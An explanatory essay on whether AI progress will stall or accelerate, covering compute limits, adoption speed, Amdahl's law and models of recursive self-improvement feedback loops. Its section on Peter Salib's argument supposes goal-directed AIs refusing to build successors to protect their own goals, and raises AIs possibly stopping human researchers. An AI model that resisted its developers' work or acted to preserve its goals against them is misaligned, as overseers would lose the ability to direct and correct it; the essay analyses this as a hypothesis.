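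Even if compute stopped growing, capability might still improve. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms would keep improving, but ever more slowly. Progress comes closest to stopping completely when compute is fixed and better algorithms need more of it, which creates the hard ceiling shown in the table above.

### Stopping by choice

People may also decide to slow AI down. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. A company that loses one site can often build at another, so opposition usually just delays construction. If most places refused, it would limit compute as other constraints do.

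Developers have also paused training themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume once it was confident of additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Individual companies made these pauses to deal with particular safety problems, and rivals can keep going in the meantime. A lasting stop would require all the leading developers to join a pause that they could verify.

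Peter Salib, a law professor, suggests that AI itself might refuse to self-improve. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable successor would threaten the original AI for the same reasons that a very capable AI would threaten people. His argument challenges the usual assumption that an AI pursuing a goal would improve itself whenever it could, because more ability makes almost any goal easier to reach.

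Salib's example is an AI with the goal of making paper clips. It builds a more capable version and gives it a copy of that goal. If the goal counts only the paper clips that each system makes itself, the two will compete for steel, and the newer one will win. To be safe, the first AI would have to make sure that its successor served the first AI's goal. This is the alignment problem, which people have not solved either, and Salib argues that an AI would mostly face the same difficulties with its successor as people do with AI.

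Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger and aligning a successor. Salib thinks roughly human-level intelligence is enough to recognise the danger but not to remove it. He therefore predicts a plateau near the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Competition could still push AIs to improve themselves, as it pushes companies now, but he cites work in game theory suggesting that AIs could cooperate more easily than people do.

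The models of 2026 already do much of the work of building their successors, and they show little sign of such reluctance. This doesn't refute Salib's argument, which is about AIs that pursue goals of their own and plan around threats to them. Current models may not be like that, or their training may have made them willing to help anyway. Developers would also have good reason to choose models that cooperate.

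Even if Salib's argument is right, it leaves a good deal of room for progress. If AIs refused to improve themselves, human researchers would lose the help of automated ones, but Salib accepts that people could continue without it. The AIs would also have reason to resume once they had solved alignment. The argument therefore counts against AI-driven acceleration, but it only weakly supports a complete halt in progress unless the AIs could also stop human researchers.

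### Why the curves have not bent

Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely mainly because none of the capabilities they measure had departed from its trend by June 2026. This is a fair response to the claim that progress has already stopped, but it is weaker evidence against a slowdown caused by a shortage of compute. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If capability follows compute, it should stay on trend until the supply of compute falters, so people who expect a stall and people who don't would both predict a steady trend before then.

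It is better evidence against the claim that ideas or data have already run out. If they had, each increase in compute should by now be bringing smaller gains than the last, unless something else was making up the difference.

Many predictions of a plateau focused on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text. There was reason to worry. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI had trouble with pretraining and built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. Yet its models kept improving for 18 months. The gains came largely from post-training, the later stages in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results, and from using far more compute for that practice. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason before they answer improved performance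 about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though each answer then cost much more to produce.

The forecasters who expected a plateau had therefore often found a real problem, but they treated one way of improving models as the only one. Developers had spare money and chips, and they moved both to whichever method gave better returns. This may happen again, and SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, so it can now use both methods at once.

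This kind of rescue has a limit. When a method is new and takes up a small part of the budget, a developer can increase spending on it tenfold without buying many more chips. Once it takes up half the budget, another tenfold increase requires a much bigger budget. A new method may also overcome the next bottleneck in ideas or data, but every method so far has needed chips, electricity and somebody willing to pay for them, so a sharp and lasting slowdown is most likely to start with a shortage of one of these.

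## The case that progress continues at the pace of people and institutions

Even if chips, data and money remain sufficient, people could still limit the pace of AI progress. Researchers may not be able to direct machines much faster than they already do, and firms may take a long time to reorganise their work around what the machines can do. These claims are separate, so someone could believe that AI research will soon be fully automated and still expect hospitals to take decades to change.

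### The work that AI leaves over

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days. Ninety of them go on work that AI can do, such as writing code, and ten go on deciding what to test and what the results mean. If AI does its share 50 times as fast, the 90 days shrink to 1.8. The other ten stay as they were, so the project takes 11.8 days and the team works about 8.5 times as fast as before. Amdahl's law puts this into a formula. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, then:

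overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 90%, the speed-up can never exceed 10, because the ten days remain even if AI's part takes no time. Making AI ten times faster at its part, by raising s from 50 to 500, therefore only takes the team from 8.5 to 9.8 times its old speed. Raising p from 90% to 95%, with s still at 50, takes the team to 14.5 times.

The ceiling rises with p, from 100 when p is 99% to 1,000 when p is 99.9%. So Amdahl's law doesn't prove that progress must stay at a human pace. People who expect a human pace must also believe that the last few per cent are a different sort of work that AI won't take over soon after the rest.

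Chess gives some reason to doubt this. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which a person and a machine played as a team, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest machines playing alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, estimates that the human stopped being useful around 2013. But it takes much longer to learn whether a research direction was good than to learn who won a chess game.

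The law also assumes that the way the project is done stays the same. If code costs almost nothing, a team might run 20 rough experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, and then the ten days of human work would shrink too. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to the Indian drug industry of the 1990s, which got round the West's research bottlenecks by inventing far cheaper ways to manufacture. But that took years of trial and dealings with regulators, so getting round a bottleneck can itself be slow.

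### Losses in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already improving itself. But he thinks friction reduces the gains from each round of improvement, so progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

Lambert's first worry is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a fixed test. But a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and the best researchers are the ones who can make many ideas work together. In post-training, he says, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at everything else. AutoML, the automatic search for better model designs, caused great excitement when he was a doctoral student, but it never changed his job.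 He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers any time soon.

Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher who moves from typing code to supervising three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy. Very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day, and Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. Copies of one model also tend to come up with the same solutions, so the hundredth copy adds little.

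Somebody must also decide who gets the chips. Lambert considers this a small source of friction, but he doubts that any company would give an AI billions of dollars' worth of computing to run experiments from start to finish.

He bases all this on his experience of building models and offers few measurements. The evidence from Anthropic partly fits his account. The Claude agents that beat two researchers on an AI safety problem organised themselves better than he suggests. But people had given them a single score to raise, which is the kind of task he would expect agents to do well.

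Agents did worse when nobody gave them a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The two cases show that judgement can remain an obstacle even when engineering no longer is, but they are too few to show how often agents would fail, and a newer model might have done better.

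METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is compatible with Lambert's view, since he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step. Further doublings of the pace would be much harder for him to explain. However, his claim that progress is "linear" is difficult to test, because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. For example, models might gain the same number of points on an index each year while their time horizon doubles.

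### Growth spurts

Progress could also speed up by itself for a while and then stop doing so. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Let A₁ be the efficiency of the process that AI cannot improve and A₂ the efficiency of the one it can. If the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency A follows from:

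1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both start at 2, which makes A equal to 1. AI then keeps doubling A₂.

| A₁ | A₂ | Overall efficiency (A) | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 2 | 32 | 1.88 | 6% |

A can never exceed 2, however good the second process becomes. This is Amdahl's law applied to computing costs instead of researchers' time. Early in the spurt, though, the feedback may be strong enough to count as self-sustaining acceleration. An observer would then see AI speeding up its own development, but couldn't tell from the speed alone that the effect was about to fade.

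A spurt can also end because one part reaches a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster. Testing a new architecture takes many more. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a small training program also took few resources to check, so it gives little idea of how AI would do on work that takes many. If AI learned to improve the neglected process, A₁ in the example, a new spurt could begin.

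### Better at research, or better at everything?

Even a lasting acceleration might be confined to AI research. The feedback loop needs AI to get better at AI research, but not at other work, such as managing a building site. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output.

Their condition for the broad kind to accelerate has two parts. Let L be the strength of the research loop, meaning the percentage rise in the pace of algorithmic improvement when algorithms get 1% better. Algorithms accelerate if L is greater than 1. Better algorithms also raise broad capabilities to some extent, but that extent may change as the algorithms improve. Let s be the percentage by which it changes for each 1% improvement. Broad capabilities accelerate only if:

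L + s > 1

If L is 1.2 and s is −0.5, their sum is 0.7. Algorithms then improve faster and faster while the growth of broad capabilities slows.

If data is scarcer for some kinds of work than for others, s could be negative. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, and more training may extend that lead to improving algorithms but not to work whose results are hard to check. Lambert has a similar worry about pretraining: a model's error will keep falling as developers add computing power, but nobody knows whether the better model will be worth more to its users.

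The split is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and coding, which matter to the economy, and might eventually spread to harder tasks. The economy could then get excellent software and new theorems while most other work changed much more slowly.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor think the economy would change slowly even if AI became good at nearly everything. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people will shape AI's effects by how they adopt it, and that this will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

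They distinguish between *invention*, the development of new methods such as large language models, *innovation*, the making of products that use those methods, and *diffusion*. Each moves at its own speed. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation. He also gives a measure for every stage and lists what slows it down.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
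|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps its users | Reliability lags behind capability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

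People often treat a benchmark result, which belongs in the first row of the table, as evidence about the last row. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. But the exam tests recall of the law, which suits a language model, more than the skills lawyers use in practice. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to score because each request has a right answer. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but that work is hard to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the work professionals are paid for.

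Turning a capability into a dependable product takes time too. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when used in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Learning is slower when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their developers could extend that practice only as fast as safety allowed, and it took them more than two decades.

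Another reason factories were slow to gain from electricity is that firms had to learn by experiment how to use it well. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors made little difference to the productivity statistics. Factory owners who simply replaced steam with electricity saved little. The big gains came when owners rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring, training and managing people differently. Nobody could have looked up how to do this, so firms worked it out one industry at a time.

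Firms adopting AI face a similar problem, because much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down where a model could read it. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy also make it hard for a model to learn a job in one company and apply that knowledge in another.

### What they have since conceded

Interest in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told their new supporters that they had misread the essay as predicting that capabilities would hit a wall. The essay predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept improving rapidly, so a disappointing or impressive model should not change anyone's confidence in it.

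They made the same argument about self-improvement. An AI could redesign itself and still face the regulators, missing data and unreformed institutions that had held back its predecessor. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious and better technology exists. In a footnote, however, they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

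By July 2026 that caveat had moved into the main argument. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk by Narayanan, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives self-improvement as the example. Narayanan still denies that anything a company achieves in its laboratory could suddenly put everybody out of work. This position is more cautious than the original essay's and easier to defend.

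When Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its research and development, Narayanan objected to inferring an intelligence explosion from the delegation of tasks. A company can delegate a task without fully automating it, automate the task without automating the process around it, and automate the process without making faster progress. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify, leaving them the hard-to-define work between those tasks.

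An example from Google shows how large that remainder can be. In May 2026 the company announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google had not released it or said how many attempts it took to write. They also accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

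Their argument about slow diffusion does not cover misuse, because a criminal with a capable model has no need to reorganise a company first. The journalist Derek Thompson finds them persuasive on the economy and much less so on danger. (Their answer to the danger is to make society more resilient, which is a matter of policy.)

### The aggressive adopters

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. A hospital needs meetings, a budget and a training programme before it installs a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Because AI can do many things and takes instructions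 in plain language, people can fit it into their work much as they would a new assistant.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that such surveys mix trivial uses with serious ones. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. Habits could not have changed enough in a year to explain the gap between 12% and 76%, so the surveys must have asked different questions or reached different doctors. Neither figure shows how often AI changed a decision.

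The rebuttal is stronger on AI companies themselves, which are lightly regulated, know how to use the technology, and put new models to work at once. If the outcome depends mainly on what happens inside a few laboratories, slow adoption in hospitals hardly matters. AI Futures adds that a superintelligence could help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. But this assumes that AI will become that capable, which is in dispute.

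The group also rejects the lesson that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from self-driving cars. It points out that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or 20 hours at the wheel, so the two decades that machines needed may reflect how inefficiently they learn from examples, which better algorithms could fix. This reply is fair where the obstacle is learning, but it is weaker on testing, since regulators will want evidence from many journeys however quickly the car learned.

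*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the comparison with electricity, arguing that AI is closer to social media, search and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. It adds that slow adoption is evidence of how institutions work, and very weak evidence about the technology itself. But it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

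Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not strictly contradict the prediction, because giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests, as Narayanan and Kapoor had said of an earlier test. But it seems to weaken the broader idea behind the prediction, that trained people are already close to the limit at such tasks.

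### What the adoption figures can settle

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). If it kept rising at that rate, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. That would be slower than predictions of overnight transformation, but faster than electrification. However, this measure counts a corner shop the same as a supermarket chain, and a firm that has automated its accounts department the same as one where somebody occasionally drafts an email with AI.

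Hours of use are more informative. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The tools have improved so much since then that these figures are better evidence that a gap exists between trying AI and relying on it than of the gap's current size.

People may also ignore a capability they already have. Narayanan told Tim O'Reilly that before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7% of paying ones used its reasoning models on a given day. He took this as proof that use lags far behind capability. But he and Kapoor also reported that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Some barriers to diffusion are therefore product design problems that a developer can fix quickly.

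McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if companies had bought the tools before redesigning the work. The survey relies on managers' own estimates, though, and profit is a poor measure of usefulness. If competition forces every firm in an industry to pass its savings on to customers through lower prices, the customers gain but profits don't rise.

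Software development is the best guide to what comes next, because AI has gone further there than in almost any other job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports. If the 180% and 30% figures described the same developers, and activity were a fair measure of speed, a rough estimate using Amdahl's law is that coding would make up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%, because the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it, would take as long as before.

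Those assumptions are generous, since 180% was the top of a range and some of the extra activity may have been worthless. Downloads are also an imperfect test, because a new program may need time to find users, people have limited attention for new software, and a program written for one company's own use may have no downloads at all. Still, the study shows that measures of effort can rise several times as much as measures of output, which is a reason to be wary of any forecast that starts from the amount of code AI writes.

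Narayanan sees the same pattern in the wider industry. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. By default, he expects the same in AI research as delegation there approaches 100%. At Anthropic, merged code rose eightfold while the models' rate of improvement only doubled, by METR's estimate. That gap supports Narayanan's view, but a doubling is much more than the modest gain he sees in software.

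These figures cannot yet test the prediction that AI's effects will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change over three years, but change would also be slow just before a sudden acceleration. When critics ask them what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045, which makes their view hard to refute in the short run. The figures are stronger evidence against forecasts that the economy would already have changed beyond recognition.

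### How slow adoption reaches the laboratory

Slow adoption by customers can hold back AI research even if the researchers themselves do not slow down. Technologik argues that, over any long period, developers can justify paying for ever larger training runs only if people use the results. It quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic could not commit to buying $1 trillion of computing a year in 2027 because it would go bankrupt if its growth came one year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. A developer that has to wait for its customers to reorganise must therefore buy chips more cautiously, unless investors will cover the difference.

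Lambert rejects a fast takeoff but still sees two or perhaps three laboratories forming an oligopoly, since only they have the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Slow adoption could weaken their hold on the market by giving rivals time to match capabilities that customers are only beginning to use. It could also strengthen that hold, because a firm that has spent years rebuilding its work around one developer's agents may be reluctant to switch, even when a cheaper model can do the job.

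## Whether the feedback loop is strong enough today

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but they disagree about how strong this effect is. Many technologies help to improve themselves, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips. Better chips run better tools for designing chips, yet chip makers have needed ever more researchers to keep up their pace. When AI gets slightly better, it helps AI research more, but the next improvement is also harder to find. Progress can keep speeding up by itself only if the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty.

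### Once round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as three numbers multiplied together:

r × e × c > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Effort includes people, the AI systems that work with them and the chips they use for experiments. If effort must triple every year for efficiency to triple, r is 1. The response of research effort to capability, e, is the proportional rise in effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The response of capability to algorithms, c, is the number of hundredths of an ECI point that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds.

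Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because training efficiency, staff numbers and computing for experiments have all grown roughly threefold a year. They set c at 6.5, the slope they get from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. This estimate treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more compute, so c could be lower for a developer with a fixed stock of chips if the best algorithms need bigger computers.

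They have almost no direct evidence about e, so they work out how large it would have to be. Since 1 × e × 6.5 must exceed 1, e must exceed about 0.15. At that value, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 of an ECI point, which raises research effort by 1%, just enough to produce the next 1% improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer version had made its research about 15% more productive.

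### Why the verdict is fragile

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate e by looking back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Spreading that gain evenly over the 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 0.09 per point, which is below the threshold. The loop then has a strength of 0.56, so each 1% improvement leads to only another 0.56%.

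The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey and is probably too high. It also describes work with Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead is that of Opus 4.8. The table shows how much the answer changes when one assumption does. The alternatives come from applying the formula and are not estimates by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Assumption | Research effort per ECI point (e) | Strength of the loop (threshold: 1) |
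|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain, spread over 16 points | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| The true gain was only twofold | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Labour makes up a third of research effort | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 0.17 | 1.13 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 0.09 | 1.18 |

The correction for labour's share of costs is hard to avoid, because researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Much of the rest went on chips, and making researchers four times as productive doesn't quadruple the number of chips.

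The gain may also have come late. Cunningham and colleagues think e has been rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But if the gain came late and labour is only a third of effort, the strength is 0.38, which is still well short.

The tenfold rate comes from an estimate covering the whole process of building a model, including post-training. Faster growth in research effort lowers r, so the tenfold rate would put the loop over the threshold only if effort had still grown no more than threefold a year. Effort may have grown faster lately. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

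We can also estimate e from research budgets. If a developer spends its money where it does the most good, e equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of making those researchers more capable. Older data suggest that one ECI point is worth as much as having 15% to 30% more copies of the model. At 30%, a developer would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to bring e up to 0.15. At 15%, even the whole budget wouldn't be quite enough. No developer publishes the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI researchers.

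The newer polls of Anthropic's staff look more dramatic, but they have the same problem with labour and chips as the earlier survey. Staff claimed that the company's latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. If research effort had really doubled, the loop would pass the threshold as long as the newer model was less than about 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5.

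So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, though the calculation can't rule out that it became strong enough soon afterwards.

### A rival calculation

Other economists use different data and get a closer result. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts by objecting to the usual models of research, in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

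He therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down research as a whole. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, so the number of automated researchers doesn't grow. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli expresses each as a ratio that has to exceed 1.

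For capability, he assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Using the spread of task lengths across 96 tasks in METR's test suite, he finds that each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above 1. This result assumes that research resembles METR's tasks, which are mostly about software. It is less clear how long a person needs to complete a task such as choosing a research direction.

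For efficiency the ratio is only 1.07. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, so it has risen only slightly faster than the effort behind it. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in published estimates, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to support one. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the draws.

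Almost half of the uncertainty comes from a single input, the rate at which efficiency improves. One source, based on what open-weight models charge for answers of a fixed quality, implies a 3.2-fold improvement each year. Used alone, that would give a ratio of about 1.4. Another counts only those algorithmic improvements that work equally well at every scale, and would give about 0.1. The choice of research inputs matters too. Tadepalli counts staff, but the total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and counting chips alone would lower his central ratio to about 0.8. (These single-source ratios are again arithmetic, not his own results.)

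Tadepalli's result is compatible with the finding that today's loop is too weak. His condition describes where past trends would eventually lead if they continued, so it could hold even if AI contributes too little now.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Tadepalli counts the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the chips those researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to training runs that did not directly produce a released model.

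Suppose AI gives a laboratory ten times as many researchers but no more chips. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing to be useful, nine out of ten will sit idle. If thinking can replace experiments, the extra researchers can design better tests, spot bad ideas before running them and get more out of each result. Economists call researchers and computing *complements* in the first case and *substitutes* in the second. The more complementary they are, the faster e falls as AI researchers multiply.

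In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to try to measure how well one can substitute for the other. Their estimates range from near-perfect complements to substitutes, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Extra researchers can make much more progress with the chips they have if small tests remain informative. If a useful test must be close to full size, the same chips can run fewer tests each year, and clever planning can only partly make up for that.

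A similar uncertainty affects how far AI's work can make up for work that only people can do. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do and σ the ease with which extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. In Tadepalli's model, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research output above this multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone:

maximum research output = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

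If AI can do half the tasks and σ is 0, the maximum research speedup is a factor of 2, as in Amdahl's law. The maximum rises to about 6 at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, and to about 59 at 0.83, the top of his range. People who agree on what AI can do today could therefore still disagree greatly about how much it could speed up research.

### The loop through revenue and chips

So far we have treated the number of chips as fixed or as growing for outside reasons. But developers earn money from better AI and use it to buy chips. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek built a general model of such connected loops in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), and Cunningham and colleagues applied it to AI developers. Revenue can pay for larger training runs and more data, which raise capability directly. It can also pay for experiments and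 for running AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

In their version, the strengths of these loops add up. A research loop of 0.6 would fade out alone, but adding a revenue loop of 0.5 would push the total over the threshold. The resulting acceleration would be broader than one driven by software because it would need more and more chips, though AI revenue would pay for them.

Cunningham and colleagues do not calibrate this wider condition, but their figures allow a crude estimate. Leading developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, models should gain about 17 ECI points a year, so revenue rises by about 6.5% per point. Multiplying this by 6.5, the response of capability to training compute, gives a revenue loop of about 0.4. Adding the central figure of 0.56 for research brings the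 total very close to 1, even before counting the chips that revenue buys for research.

That sum is generous because it attributes all revenue growth to better models, although some must come from customers discovering models they could have bought earlier. If such discovery explains half the growth, the strength of the revenue loop falls to about 0.2. The sum also uses the fourfold survey figure without correcting it for labour. Finally, the model treats spending on chips as rising in proportion to revenue, although most of the money for chips still comes from outside investors.

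The loop also takes time because factories and data centres have to be built. It appears weak so far across the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

The revenue loop depends on how much of AI's value developers keep, so a commodity market would weaken it, unless users' gains made the economy grow fast enough to attract the investment in some other way.

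### Gain, hardness and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the research loop with a number that works like the reproduction number of an infection:

R = χa/σ

The gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI could add to the productivity of later research. Only a fraction of it, χ, survives reviewing, testing and building into the next model. Hardness, σ (not the σ in Tadepalli's formula), is how much each advance reduces the productivity of further work. Suppose a 1% advance could make later research 3% more productive, half of that gain survives, and the advance makes the next one 1% harder. Then R is 1.5, and gains grow from one generation to the next. If hardness doubles, R falls to 0.75 and gains shrink.

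In Burtsev's basic model, a developer that hires more people or buys more chips makes faster progress but doesn't change R, because spending isn't in the formula for R. Just after R passes 1, gains multiply so slowly that an observer could easily mistake them for ordinary progress.

Delay limits how fast the gains can multiply, because an improvement in AI cannot help research until it is built into a working model. If that takes six months and R is 1.5, an extra gain takes at least ten months to double, however much computing power the developer has. Halving the delay halves that time. We can learn little about this delay from METR's time horizon or a count of merged code. It may depend more on how long training and safety testing take.

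R can also fall back below 1. In Burtsev's example, there is a limit to what current methods can achieve, and hardness rises as AI approaches it. Hardness doubles halfway to the limit and reaches five times its starting value at 80% of the way. A gain that was easily large enough at the start might be too small near the limit, unless a scientific breakthrough moved it.

His model also allows improvements to spread between laboratories. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement returns 0.7 of its value to the company that made it and 0.4 to the other. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Estimates for one company could therefore fail to show an acceleration in the industry as a whole. Such an acceleration would be less likely to leave one company far ahead, because it depends on improvements spreading.

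### Has the pace doubled?

Developers mostly test the loop by measuring the speed of development. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". Anthropic also judged the model far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

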